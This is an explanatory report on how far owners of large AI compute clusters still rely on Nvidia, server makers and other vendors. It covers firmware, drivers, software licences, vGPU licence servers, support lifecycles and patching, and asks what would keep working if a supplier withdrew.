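# What the owner of an AI cluster still depends on its vendors for

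## What ownership transfers and what the owner keeps buying

An AI cluster is a group of servers that work together on one computing job, usually training or running an AI model. Most of the computation runs on accelerators, which are AI chips such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. A large cluster can hold 100,000 of them or more. A developer that needs a cluster can rent it from a cloud company or buy the machines. The buyer owns the hardware but not the software inside it, and the purchase doesn't include the parts or skill needed for repairs, so the owner keeps buying from its suppliers for as long as the cluster runs.

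A customer who rents a cluster can lose access within minutes, whatever notice the contract requires, because the provider controls the accounts used to reach the machines. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rents capacity from SpaceX for about $1.25 billion a month, and either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. That notice period would not technically prevent SpaceX from closing Anthropic's accounts sooner.

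In this report, "withdrawal" means that a supplier ends updates, licences, repairs, parts or service for someone who already owns the hardware. If a supplier withdrew tomorrow, would anything in a developer's own cluster stop? If not, how long would it take for the withdrawal to matter?

### From the chip outward

Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, is a useful example because outsiders have been inside it. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, assembled the cluster in 122 days in 2024. The hardware-review site ServeTheHome toured it when about 100,000 accelerators were running in four halls. The tour is adequate for identifying who supplied what, though it was not neutral. Supermicro, which made the servers on show, sponsored it, and Tom's Hardware's *First in-depth look at Elon Musk's 100,000 GPU AI cluster* notes that xAI blurred parts of the video and that a non-disclosure agreement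 covered details such as the size of the pumps.

The cluster's central component is the accelerator, in this case Nvidia's H100, which Nvidia designs and contract manufacturers make. Its memory shares a package with the processor, so an owner has to replace them together. The buyer owns the accelerator outright and can run, sell or scrap it, but has no right to buy another. SpaceX told investors in its 2026 share-offering papers, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that only a small number of qualified suppliers make the servers, network equipment and GPUs it needs, and that it buys all its GPUs by purchase order, without long-term contracts. If even SpaceX has no such contract, a smaller owner should not assume that anyone has promised it replacements in three years.

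Supermicro's *Success Story xAI Colossus Cluster* (2024) describes servers that each hold eight H100s, with eight servers to a rack, or 64 accelerators per rack. If every rack followed that pattern, 100,000 accelerators would fill about 1,560 racks. The buyer owns the boards, fans and power supplies, but the server maker keeps the designs and the stock of matching parts.

The owner of a cluster has weaker rights over its software than over its hardware. No device in the rack starts without firmware, the low-level software that it stores or loads at start-up. Accelerators of this class accept firmware only if it carries the maker's cryptographic signature, so an owner cannot write its own. The operating system and programs use the accelerator through another piece of software, the driver. Under Nvidia's *Terms of Sale* for its online marketplace, every software offering is licensed, not sold.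 Nvidia's driver licence forbids users to bypass any technical limit or authentication mechanism, or to transfer the software except where the licence expressly allows it. It also does not permit the use of the software for Nvidia's GeForce consumer cards in data centres. An owner that used consumer cards as emergency replacements would therefore own the cards but have no right to run them in a data centre with Nvidia's driver.

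Nvidia's Software License Agreement of May 2026 sets out two kinds of licence for paid products (Nvidia, 2026). A subscription lasts for a fixed period, normally with support and updates included in the price, and the right to use the software ends automatically when that period ends. Under a perpetual licence, the customer may keep using the software at its "last-supported level" after support ends. In both cases, Nvidia or its licensors still own the software, and the customer may not decompile the parts that come without source code or transfer the agreement to another company without Nvidia's signed approval. The limit on transfers could cause problems in a merger or a second-hand sale, because the buyer of a server gets title to the hardware but not the software licence. Large buyers may well negotiate better terms than the published ones.

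Nvidia's NVLink connects accelerators directly within a server, and in newer systems across a whole rack, far faster than an ordinary network would. The buyer owns these links, but Nvidia licenses NMX-M, its software for managing them, as a revocable subscription counted per GPU. Between racks, Supermicro reports that Colossus uses Spectrum-X, Nvidia's version of Ethernet, and ServeTheHome found connections of 400 gigabits a second. The owner therefore depends on one company for the accelerators, the links inside the server and the network outside it.

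ServeTheHome's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* describes the cluster's liquid cooling. Each rack has a coolant distribution unit, whose pumps, heat exchanger and controls circulate liquid coolant past the chips and transfer the heat to the building's water. That water carries the heat out to chillers and returns cooler. Supermicro, the server maker, also supplied the coolant distribution units, cold plates and manifolds in its racks. The building's own contractors handle the chillers and large pipes.

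An AI cluster's load jumps up and down within milliseconds as its accelerators start and finish their steps together, so xAI's engineers installed Tesla battery packs in Memphis to absorb the jumps. Some of the electricity came from gas turbines that xAI did not own. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, counted roughly 400 megawatts of turbines from the rental company Solaris in use by xAI while xAI was building its second cluster, Colossus 2. xAI accounted for 1,140 megawatts of Solaris's order book. About 240 of those were at the first Colossus site, and a joint venture majority-owned by Solaris was to hold the other 900.

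A developer can also control a cluster's design without owning the project. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* reports that OpenAI controls the design of the cluster, racks, cooling and power system for a planned one-gigawatt campus in Milam County, Texas, while SoftBank's side builds and owns the project. Control over design determines which suppliers a cluster will depend on, but it gives no power over those suppliers afterwards.

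Colossus dates from 2024, and Nvidia's product has changed since. Its current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, comes as a whole rack that combines seven kinds of chip and five kinds of tray. Nvidia says it engineered the system as one piece, with a supply chain of more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries, according to Mitchell (2026), *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*. In 2024, a buyer could in principle have paired Nvidia's accelerators with another company's switches. The more of the rack one company designs as a unit, the harder it is to replace a single layer after a withdrawal.

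### What happens when a supplier leaves

A withdrawal can affect a cluster in three ways. Something may stop working at once, such as a program that needs to renew its licence and can't. Something may keep working but stop improving, such as a driver that still runs but no longer gets security fixes. Many owners choose this state for a while by running "frozen software", a working set of firmware, drivers and libraries that they don't update. Or the cluster may wear down as parts fail and nobody replaces them. How fast that happens depends on the annual failure rate (the share of devices that fail in a year) and the spare pool (the working parts or servers that the owner holds in reserve).

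An owner whose Nvidia support entitlement lapses may lose its fixes, its replacements and its route to new licences on the same day, though the consequences will arrive on very different schedules. The entitlement is a paid, time-limited right to technical help. Nvidia says it can also include software updates, access to its licensing system, and return material authorization (RMA), the process by which Nvidia takes back a failed part and replaces it. Without an active entitlement, the owner has only the limited standard warranty on the hardware.

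An owner can lose the right to use a program without losing the ability to run it. When Nvidia's software agreement ends, the customer must promptly stop using the software and destroy its copies. But Nvidia also warrants that, to its knowledge, its enterprise products contain no disabling code when delivered, so a program with no licence check would keep running after termination, though unlawfully. An owner that honours its contracts would have to stop at once, while one that does not, or whose government tells it not to, could keep using the version it has. Much of the disagreement over how dependent owners are comes from people having different kinds of owner in mind.

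A supplier might also have direct access to the cluster. Nvidia offers a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that reports where accelerators are running. Nvidia says the tool cannot disable a GPU or change its behaviour (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). When Jacobs wrote, operators could decline to install it. Nvidia has since said that it will require the tool at neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for refusal. One possible penalty is that Nvidia would withdraw support from operators that refuse to run the tool.

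The table gives the effect expected for each dependency from the contracts and hardware alone. The last column lists what still has to be tested against the evidence. "Bare metal" in the second row means running programs directly on a server, without dividing it into virtual machines. vGPU is the Nvidia software that shares a GPU among virtual machines. It checks for a licence, which it gets from a licence server hosted by Nvidia or the owner.

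| Dependency | Expected effect of withdrawal | Still to test |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware already on the devices | Stays as it is | Whether any device needs its maker's help to restart, or to accept a replacement part |
| Driver and libraries on bare metal | Stays as it is | How long frozen software remains safe and useful |
| vGPU on shared accelerators | May stop at once | What the software does when it cannot renew its licence |
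| Other subscription software | The right to use it stops at once; the program may run on | Which products check for a licence |
| NMX-M for the NVLink connections | Unclear | Whether the links carry traffic without it |
| Replacement accelerators and server parts | Wears down | How fast, and how far spares slow it |
| Network switches, cables and optics | Wears down; switch software stays as it is | Whether any switch needs an active licence |
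| Coolant distribution units | Wears down, a rack at a time | Whether anyone but the maker can service them |
| Rented turbines | Stops at once, for the power they supply | Nothing: the rental company owns them |
| Fleet Intelligence | Nothing stops, by Nvidia's account | Whether a remote shut-off exists by any route |
| Vendor's staff who run the machines on the buyer's site | May stop at once | Whether running jobs survive the loss of the vendor's control system |

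If a vendor withdrew, the entries that might stop at once are software with a licence check and anything that another company owns or runs. Hardware that the buyer owns outright is listed only among the things that wear down. This is the main reason to expect that a vendor's withdrawal would affect an owner very differently from the closing of a cloud account. That conclusion depends on the firmware row, and it would be wrong if an accelerator could not restart without its maker.

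### Who the owner is

The same withdrawal hurts some owners more than others, largely because they differ in size. A big company can employ its own technicians and keep its own spare pool. SpaceX has the scale for both, and its size suggests that it keeps a large pool at Colossus. A reserve of 1 percent of 100,000 accelerators is 1,000 accelerators, or 125 full servers, which would supply repairs for some time. But owners normally refill a spare pool through the vendor, so after a withdrawal the pool only shrinks. Nvidia's hardware support terms, for example, include RMA service for spare parts, so an owner can return a failed spare like any other part.

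Global AI is a newer and much smaller owner. In March 2026 it announced that it had completed its deployment of Nvidia GB300 NVL72 racks in Endicott, New York. It said it was "actively deploying" 7,000 GB300s, with 16 megawatts of initial load. According to Global AI (2026), Supermicro made the server platforms for those racks. The company provides infrastructure to others and does not present itself as a model developer, but a young developer that bought the same racks would be in much the same position. If the 7,000 are single accelerators, a 1 percent reserve is 70, slightly less than one rack.

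An owner may have no direct support arrangement with Nvidia, because customers can also buy Nvidia support through a reseller or a server maker. If the server maker withdraws, the owner may lose access to Nvidia's repairs too, even if Nvidia itself has decided nothing. An owner with its own technicians can still find out which part has failed, but one that has always left diagnosis to the server maker has to learn it after that help is gone.

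At the far end of the range, the vendor runs the hardware on the buyer's own site. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells this arrangement as AI Factories. The customer supplies the floor space and power, and AWS "deploys and manages the infrastructure" (AWS, 2025). According to Verdict's *AWS introduces AI Factories for on-premises AI infrastructure*, AWS and Nvidia are working with the company HUMAIN on a site in Saudi Arabia for up to 150,000 AI chips, in a data centre that HUMAIN operates. In TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure*, one consultant said that somebody has to install and maintain the hardware at each customer's site, and another analyst noted that Dell, Lenovo and HPE had been selling to such customers for two years.

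It is unclear whether this customer owns a cluster at all, because AWS does not state in its FAQ who holds title to the machines. AWS does state that only its own personnel may operate them, and that customers reach them through the same console and programming interfaces as the AWS Region, the group of Amazon data centres, to which the site belongs. The customer decides which accounts get access, training and inference stay on the site unless the customer chooses otherwise, and AWS says that its staff have no means of logging in to the host machines or reading their memory. These measures protect the customer's data from AWS but do not oblige AWS to keep the service running. A customer that reaches its accelerators through an AWS account can lose access to them as a renter can, even with the racks in its own building.

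## Running accelerators without new firmware and drivers

An owner that keeps its machines in its own building and uses them without a cloud account must still be able to turn them on. Servers restart often, after power cuts, repairs or crashes. If any step between power-on and a running program required a response from Nvidia, and Nvidia withdrew its service, the cluster would lose each server the next time it restarted.

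### From power-on to a running program

When the DGX B200, Nvidia's own server with eight Blackwell accelerators, is powered on, a small separate computer called the baseboard management controller (BMC) starts first. It manages the fans and power supplies. According to Nvidia's *Known Issues* for this server, the BMC is usually available within 3 minutes but can take 10. The server's start-up firmware, the BIOS, then finds the processors, memory and accelerators and starts the operating system. Each accelerator loads its own firmware, called the VBIOS, from a memory chip on its board.

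Security hardware checks signatures as this firmware loads. Nvidia takes no part in the check, so it can't refuse at that stage. The company signs each firmware file once, before release, with a secret key. The device already holds the matching public key and uses it to check that the file is genuine and unaltered, without a network connection.

Secure Boot is the check that a server's BIOS makes on the program that loads the operating system. It relies on Microsoft certificates from 2011, which began to expire in June 2026. Nvidia's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* covers a BIOS update that adds Microsoft's 2023 key, which authorises later changes to the list of accepted signatures. A server without the update still starts its existing software, since the BIOS doesn't reject a loader just because a certificate has expired. But it may eventually fail to start a newer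 operating system whose loader carries only a newer signature. The owner could then turn Secure Boot off, but would lose its protection.

Once Linux is running, it loads Nvidia's driver. The driver copies another piece of signed firmware from the server's disk to the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor that manages the rest of the accelerator. This firmware comes in the driver package, so an owner that keeps the package has both the driver and the firmware. On an eight-accelerator server, a program called Fabric Manager then sets up the switches that join the accelerators. Finally, the application, such as a training script, calls CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. CUDA's libraries turn operations such as matrix multiplication into work for the accelerator and pass it to the driver.

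Nvidia's published requirements for this sequence don't include contact with the company. *Version 580.126.16(Linux)* (Nvidia, 2026), which covers a driver released in February 2026, lists the supported operating systems, the oldest VBIOS that certain accelerators need, and the matching versions of companion tools. The owner of a DGX B200 has to download firmware manually from Nvidia's support portal, since the machine doesn't fetch it automatically.

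A list of requirements can't rule out an undocumented check, and there is little independent evidence. The best is a customer's post on Nvidia's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*. The customer, who has no Nvidia support licence, describes A100, H100 and other Nvidia accelerators at a financial company's "air-gapped" site (one with no outside connection). This single account is unverified and omits how long the servers had run and how often they had restarted. An owner can get better evidence by disconnecting a few of its own servers from outside networks, cutting their power and checking whether a job runs after they restart.

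Some optional functions do contact Nvidia. One is remote attestation, part of confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from whoever operates the machine. The accelerator produces a signed report of the firmware it is running. A verifier compares the report with Nvidia's reference values and checks that Nvidia hasn't revoked the certificates. Nvidia runs an online verifier. Customers can run their own, but it normally still gets the reference values and revocation status from Nvidia. If Nvidia's servers stopped responding, the customer's own security rules might block data from being sent to a working accelerator. A developer running its own models on bare metal has little reason to use attestation, because it is the operator. Licence checks for vGPU are another exception, covered in a separate section.

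So a bare-metal cluster should restart without Nvidia's permission. Whether it restarts reliably depends on how good its last firmware was.

### A fault that took sixty days to appear

On Nvidia's B200 and B300 servers, the driver could hang after about 60 days of continuous running, a fault that a short acceptance test would have missed. Nvidia traced the cause to the VBIOS code that manages NVLink connections, where a counter tracks the total time spent processing NVLink messages. The release described in Nvidia's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* fixed the fault on the B200. Installing the new accelerator firmware takes about ten and a half minutes.

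Google rents out B200s, and Google Cloud's *Known issues* recommends that customers avoid the problem by resetting the accelerators at least once every 60 days, which doesn't require new firmware. An owner with frozen software could have done the same. Even if each reset took a server offline for an hour, the roughly six resets a year would take up less than 0.1 percent of its time.

An owner would have struggled to find this out alone. Servers started in the same week would all reach 60 days in the same week, so a cluster that had run well for two months could suddenly hang in many places. A good operations team might have noticed the link with running time and tried regular resets, but it couldn't have found the counter, because Nvidia doesn't publish the VBIOS source code. Even Google, with its many engineers, credits Nvidia with identifying the fault.

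Other faults are harder to work around. In a later B300 release, Nvidia changed the power management settings because some systems, in rare cases, had more uncorrectable memory errors and data errors than expected. An owner without that release can restart failed jobs and retire the worst accelerators, but can't fix the cause. In November 2025, Nvidia (2025) added a driver workaround for a hardware deadlock under heavy load. An owner with an earlier driver could only have tried to keep the load down, which would have meant getting less work out of the cluster.

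Other B300 fixes concern start-up. One BMC update fixed a fault that could stop a system from powering on after a shutdown. A BIOS update fixed a hang that occurred while the server was detecting its devices. An owner that had frozen its software before those releases might have lost servers at a restart, without any decision by Nvidia.

An owner may also need firmware from the server maker to fix problems with accelerators. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article on the XE9680 describes H100 and H200 accelerators that disappear from the server and sometimes return after a full power cut. Dell first recommends new firmware, including for the retimers, which are chips that clean up the electrical signals between the processors and the accelerators. An owner cut off by Dell would have had to get that firmware some other way, even if Nvidia still supported them.

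Most of these repairs came soon after the products were released. Nvidia's (2026) release notes for the GB200 NVL72 rack list six versions of the system software between June 2025 and March 2026. A developer that lost access to updates in the first months would be left with faults that had been fixed by the time another owner froze its software two years later. Buying the newest accelerators just before updates are expected to stop is therefore riskier than buying the previous generation.

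### What a frozen set has to contain

An owner that expects to lose vendor support can prepare by keeping copies of all the drivers and firmware it might need to reinstall. Nvidia's firmware archive for the DGX B200 covers power supplies from Delta and LiteOn, signal chips from Broadcom and Astera Labs, network adapters from Intel, and storage drives from Samsung, Micron and Kioxia. An owner that lost access to Nvidia's support portal would therefore lose its usual source of firmware for these eight companies' parts, although it might get some of it from them directly.

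The owner needs to keep older firmware versions as well as the latest one. On the B200, an update from a very old VBIOS straight to a recent one may fail because Nvidia changed the structure of the data in between, so the owner has to install an intermediate version first. A spare tray of accelerators that has sat on a shelf since delivery may carry old firmware, and the owner must update the whole tray, since Nvidia doesn't allow updates to single components within it. The owner can do this from files it already has, but if it never saved the intermediate version, it may be unable to update a working spare.

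Starting with firmware bundle 26.07.1, the retimers cannot be rolled back to an earlier bundle, even though the retimer firmware is identical in both. An owner should test a new bundle on a few servers before installing it everywhere, especially if it might be the last update the owner gets.

Drivers and firmware also depend on each other. Nvidia warns that driver 580.126.16 won't start on some Hopper accelerators (the generation that includes the H100) if their VBIOS firmware is too old. An owner that saves a new driver without the matching firmware could find that the driver doesn't work. The frozen set, including the operating system, has to be a combination that the owner has actually run.

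The operating system is probably the part of a frozen set that goes out of date fastest. Part of the driver runs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and has to match it closely. In a forum post, *RTX Pro 6000 Workstation - No devices were found*, a user's log shows driver 580.105.08 built for one exact kernel version. Small kernel updates can cause failures. Nvidia found that Fabric Manager failed to start on one release of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 because a networking package lacked a file it needed, though it started normally on an older kernel of the same operating system. An owner that freezes its driver may have to freeze its kernel as well, and then it stops receiving Linux security fixes, even though no vendor has withdrawn them.

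Frozen software also limits which new programs and hardware the owner can add. According to Nvidia's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions*, the R535 driver branch supports CUDA 12 but needs an extra compatibility package to run CUDA 13 programs. Old programs keep working, but a new version of a framework such as PyTorch may be built for CUDA 13, and the owner would then have to build it for CUDA 12 or do without. The limit on hardware is firmer, since an owner frozen on driver 580.126.16 couldn't use it to run accelerators newer than Blackwell, the latest generation it supports.

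A developer that mainly wants to keep training and serving its own models can tolerate these drawbacks for a while, because it controls its own code and can keep it compatible with the old libraries. A company that rents out accelerators has less choice, because its customers bring their own software and expect it to run.

### How long Nvidia maintains a driver

Even an owner in good standing gets fixes for only a limited time. Nvidia groups its data-centre drivers into numbered branches, and its *Driver Lifecycle* sets out how long it supports each kind. A production branch gets bug fixes and security updates for up to one year, and a long-term support branch gets them for three years on a "reasonable effort basis". Nvidia also releases new-feature branches for early adopters, with no set support period.

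| Branch | Type | End of support |
|---|---|---|
| R535 | Long-term support | June 2026 |
| R610 | New feature | August 2026 |
| R595 | Production | March 2027 |
| R580 | Long-term support | June 2028 |

Nvidia's general policy for its enterprise products provides even shorter support. Nvidia says in its support guide that it generally maintains the latest version and the one before it, with exceptions only by contract. It publishes a schedule with longer periods for driver updates, but describes it as general guidance that can change at its discretion.

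An owner that wants to freeze its software should therefore choose R580 over R595, although R595 is newer. If Nvidia withdrew only from that owner and kept publishing R580 updates for everyone else, the owner would still learn about faults in its driver until mid-2028. It might also be able to get the updates themselves. Ubuntu's *NVIDIA GPU Driver Updates* describes how the Linux distribution packages Nvidia's drivers and distributes them to its users, with an average of two updates a month. Whether a cut-off owner could lawfully use those copies depends on the licence and the reason for the withdrawal. If Nvidia stopped making updates, Ubuntu would have no new ones to distribute.

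Nvidia has a good record of supporting old chips. Its R580 driver branch covers the V100, a data-centre accelerator released in 2017, so that card can receive driver fixes for about eleven years. TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026) reports that three old generations of related consumer cards will get security-only updates through 2028. An H100 or B200 owner is therefore unlikely to lose driver updates early because of the chip's age. That would happen only if Nvidia or a government decided to cut off that owner in particular.

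### Security after the last patch

Nvidia discloses flaws in its drivers several times a year. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA reveal more GPU driver security flaws for May 2026* (2026) notes that the previous two bulletins came out in January 2026 and October 2025. May's worst flaw, CVE-2026-24187, scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* describes it as a use-after-free bug, which means the driver keeps using memory after releasing it. An attacker who gets control of that memory may be able to run code, gain wider privileges or steal data. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among American researchers, sent its members an advisory rated high.

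The flaw has a local attack vector, meaning that an attacker must already be able to run something on the server. An owner with frozen software could have reduced the danger by controlling who runs code there. It could give each project its own servers, keep outsiders' programs off them, and wipe machines between users. Those measures would remove much of the risk for a company that trains models with its own staff. They do less for a company that rents out its servers, because its customers have the access an attacker needs.

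Old drivers were common at the air-gapped site even though nobody had withdrawn anything. If each entry without a count in the customer's list is a single server, 28 of its 55 accelerators ran R535. Four more ran R575, which isn't on OSG's list of affected branches with updates, so fixing them would probably have required changing branch. Every update also had to go through an offline transfer and a change-control process. The customer asked Nvidia whether it needed to patch at all, given the isolation. For a single flaw with a local attack vector, on a closed network with trusted users, a careful owner could reasonably decide to wait.

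A driver that was reasonably safe on the day of a withdrawal becomes a little less safe with every patch Nvidia issues to others, because attackers can compare the old driver with the new one and work out what changed. On 30 September 2026, Nvidia disclosed 98 flaws in its display driver in one bulletin, 63 of them rated high, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). Some were in firmware. Support for R535 had ended three months earlier, so an owner still on it could not count on a fix.

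Without new firmware and drivers, isolation is the main defence left, and many operators do it badly. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security firm Lava found more than 2,000 servers exposing Nvidia's monitoring tool, DCGM Exporter, to the open internet without a password. The servers had over 12,000 accelerators between them, including H100s and B300s, and were exposed while Nvidia was still supporting all its customers. A flaw in the tool let anyone who could reach certain debugging pages crash it, and the strain on memory could slow jobs on the same machine. An owner who could no longer update the software could still have handled this flaw by closing the tool's network port to outsiders and capping its memory use.

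### What the owner can maintain itself

Nvidia has published the source code of the part of its driver that runs inside the Linux kernel, under MIT and GPL licences that let anyone change and use it. An owner with good kernel programmers could therefore adapt a frozen driver to a new Linux kernel instead of freezing the operating system too. The owner could also copy some security fixes from later public versions into the frozen driver. For example, one of the May 2026 flaws, CVE-2026-24199, is a timing error in a kernel module, and an outside programmer can repair that sort of fault once Nvidia's corrected source is public.

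The open part depends on the closed GSP firmware, as a user notes in *Xid 119 GSP Timeout on RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell (575.64.3) under Load*. The user's accelerator failed when the GSP, the processor that runs this firmware, stopped responding. Most of CUDA is also closed, including the library that programs use to reach the driver and the libraries that do the heavy mathematics. NCCL, which moves data between accelerators during training, is open, and owners do modify it.

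A capable owner could keep Nvidia's software running on newer versions of Linux for years and patch a minority of its flaws. It couldn't repair the 60-day hang or the memory errors, because those fixes were in signed firmware, so it would have to find workarounds by experiment. Small owners couldn't do even the kernel work alone, but several of them could split the cost, since the licences allow them to share the modified code.

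### AMD accelerators and Google's TPUs

AMD's customers have more of the source code than Nvidia's do. AMD's kernel driver, amdgpu, is part of Linux, so developers who change the kernel normally keep the driver working. ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, was still largely open source as of version 7, released in September 2025, including its compiler and mathematical libraries. If AMD withdrew, an owner could fix a bug in matrix multiplication or add support for a new framework without asking anyone. An owner of Nvidia hardware would usually have to work around the closed library.

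Unlike its open software, AMD's firmware comes as signed files without source code, as Nvidia's does, and an owner can't write a replacement. A fault like the 60-day hang would leave AMD's customers in the same position as Nvidia's. The open software is worth most to a large developer that already employs compiler and kernel engineers, because a small one would be allowed to fix the software but have nobody to do it.

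TPUs put an owner in a weaker position than either. For years Google's outside customers could only rent them, but in December 2025 Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, said that Anthropic had ordered complete racks of Ironwood TPUs. Some of the software is open, including JAX, Google's framework for writing models, and much of the XLA compiler. But Google supplies the part of the compiler that produces TPU programs, and the runtime that loads them onto the chips, in a closed library called libtpu.

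That library has to compile every new model before a TPU can run it. A frozen copy should keep compiling new models, so training could continue after updates end. But if the compiler crashed on a new design or produced a slow program, the owner could only rewrite the model until the problem went away. Google wrote this software for machines in its own data centres, so a buyer should test that it starts and compiles without a connection to Google before relying on it.

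TPU owners would also have fewer people to ask, because hardly anyone outside Google has run their own TPU cluster. Nvidia's customers publish the faults they find and how to fix them, so an owner that Nvidia had cut off could still have read about the 60-day reset on Google's website.

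## Software licences and licence servers

Frozen firmware and drivers don't expire, but some of the software Nvidia sells to run on top of them does. Most of it comes in a package, Nvidia AI Enterprise, which combines programs with technical support. An owner that let its licence lapse would lose the right to use those programs. The lapse would also reduce its computing power mainly if it used vGPU to share its accelerators among virtual machines (VMs).

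### What Nvidia AI Enterprise contains and costs

Nvidia reserves several parts of the package for paying customers, according to its *Overview*. These include NIM, a set of ready-made services for running trained models, and vGPU for Compute, the version of vGPU meant for AI and other calculation, not graphics. Buyers also get technical support and long-lived versions of the software, which Nvidia patches without changing how other programs use them. The package also includes Run:ai, which divides a cluster's accelerators among jobs, and Omniverse, a set of tools for industrial simulation. CUDA and the ordinary driver aren't among the paid extras.

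Nvidia charges for every GPU in a server that runs any of this software. Nvidia's *Pricing* gives these list prices:

| Licence | Price per GPU |
|---|---|
| One-year subscription | $4,500 |
| Three-year subscription | $13,500 |
| Five-year subscription | $18,000 |
| Perpetual licence with five years of support | $22,500 |

At the one-year price, subscriptions for 1,000 accelerators cost $4.5 million a year. A cluster of 100,000 would cost $450 million, though a buyer that large would surely negotiate and may not need the package. Qualifying universities and startups pay a quarter of the list price. A startup in Nvidia's Inception programme can buy at most 64 discounted one-year subscriptions in any 12 months, enough for eight servers with eight accelerators each.

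The perpetual licence costs $4,500 more per GPU than the five-year subscription. After the first five years, its owner can renew support annually. If Nvidia refuses to sell more support, the owner can still lawfully use the software.

Nvidia includes a five-year subscription with each H100 PCIe, H100 NVL and H200 NVL card, and a three-year one with the A800 40GB Active. (Its price list gives five years for the A800, so an A800 owner should check the expiry date on its own account.) The offer doesn't cover H100s on eight-accelerator boards, the kind in Colossus. Nvidia's DGX servers include the subscription if they use Hopper accelerators, but buyers of Blackwell DGX servers pay for it separately.

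The included five-year subscription starts 90 days after Nvidia ships the card to the server maker, and the owner can't change that date. For a card shipped on 1 January 2024, the subscription ends in late March 2029. An owner that received the card in January 2025 would already have lost nine months of it.

### The right to use a program and the check that enforces it

Nvidia doesn't enforce every licence with a technical check. It says that customers need its licence system only for the vGPU for Compute drivers. An owner that kept using NIM after its subscription ended would break its contract, but the licence system wouldn't slow its accelerators. The owner would still need local copies of NIM's software and models, because they come from Nvidia's online catalogue. Nvidia also hosts the control system for some Run:ai customers, who could lose access to it if they lost their accounts.

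Ordinary CUDA work on bare metal needs neither a paid licence nor a licence server, judging by Nvidia's statement about the licence system and its list of paid extras. OpenMetal, a hosting company, likewise says in *NVIDIA AI Enterprise what you pay for and whether you need it* that PyTorch, community CUDA containers and almost any open model run at full performance without NVIDIA AI Enterprise.

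Graphics software is the exception on bare metal. According to Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference*, the company's virtual workstation product needs a licence to use a physical GPU fully, even without virtual machines. An AI developer has little reason to install the product.

Under its main software agreement, Nvidia can end a customer's licence for a free product for any reason with 30 days' written notice, but it needs specific grounds to end a paid licence early. The driver and the CUDA toolkit have their own licences, so this clause may not apply to them, but a developer that depends on them should have its lawyers read those licences too.

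### How a shared GPU checks its licence

Before the first licence check, an administrator copies a small file called a client configuration token onto each VM. The token identifies the licence server the VM should use and, by Nvidia's default, expires after 12 years. When the VM starts, its share of the GPU runs at full speed while the driver requests a licence. The server grants one from the pool the owner has bought, and the VM returns it when it shuts down.

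A VM that crashes does not return its licence. Nvidia (2025) warns that the server can keep the licence assigned to the crashed VM for seven days, so a company whose VMs often crash can run out of licences it has paid for. The company can avoid this by shortening the loan period.

Each grant has an end date, and the driver has to renew it over the network while the VM runs. In a sample status report in Nvidia's *Licensing*, the licence on a shared H100 expires the next day. Renewal can fail if the clocks on the VM and the server disagree. Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license* describes requests that fail because the two clocks differ by more than 10 minutes, often after the change to or from daylight saving time. An owner with an isolated network therefore has to synchronise the clocks itself.

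If a licensed VM loses contact with a licence server hosted by Nvidia, it keeps its full performance for seven days by default and then slows down. An owner that hosts the server can set a different period. A VM that starts and can't get a licence has only 20 minutes before Nvidia cuts its computing performance to "an idle level". Either VM regains full performance as soon as it gets a valid licence.

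A VM returns its licence when it shuts down, so one that restarted on the second day of an outage would probably have 20 minutes left, not five days. The owner's best response to an outage is to leave every VM running. A company that rents out VMs can't easily do that, because its customers start and stop them all day.

Nvidia's documents are inconsistent about the penalty. In its general guide to AI Enterprise, Nvidia says the software runs with or without a connection to the licence server, so that connection problems don't disrupt users. An owner should still plan for the time limits, because the guide that describes them is more specific and shows a driver from the R595 branch, which Nvidia still supports. Nvidia's *Luxmark causes a segmentation fault on an unlicensed Linux client* (2026) describes a program that crashes because CUDA is off on an unlicensed vGPU. An accelerator without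 CUDA is no more useful for training or serving a model than one running at idle speed.

### Nvidia's licence server or the owner's

The Cloud License Service runs on Nvidia's own portal. It saves the owner from maintaining a server, but if Nvidia cut off access to the portal, the cluster's VMs could stay licensed for a week at most under the default settings. The Delegated License Service runs in the owner's building, and Nvidia describes it as "fully disconnected" from the portal. The owner downloads a licence file, loads it by hand, and can then issue licences to its VMs without contacting Nvidia.

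The file is valid for up to three years from the download. According to Nvidia, version 3.4 of the licence system introduced this limit, and the server displays warnings for the last 90 days. If Nvidia withdrew when an owner's newest file was two years old, the owner would have one year left. Downloading a new file every month takes very little effort and would leave the owner almost three years.

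Even a perpetual vGPU licence depends on Nvidia, because the licence file lasts at most three years and only Nvidia can issue the next one. An owner that had paid $22,500 per GPU and then lost access to Nvidia's portal could be unable to run vGPU at full speed once its file expired, despite still having the right to use it.

A new file probably doesn't extend a subscription either. Nvidia tracks the end of each entitlement (the right the customer has bought) separately from the other dates. Nvidia's *Licensing Issues* advises customers to have their VMs take out licences at least a day before an entitlement ends, so that the VMs move smoothly to the next one. An owner with six months left on its subscription should expect six months of licences, whatever the date on the file.

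Licence servers on version 3.3 or earlier may not be subject to the three-year limit, but they can't issue licences to AI Enterprise 6.0 or later. An owner that updated its vGPU drivers but not its licence server could have the same problem. Nvidia provides server updates only to customers with an active support subscription, so the owner has to save matching versions of the drivers and the server before it loses access.

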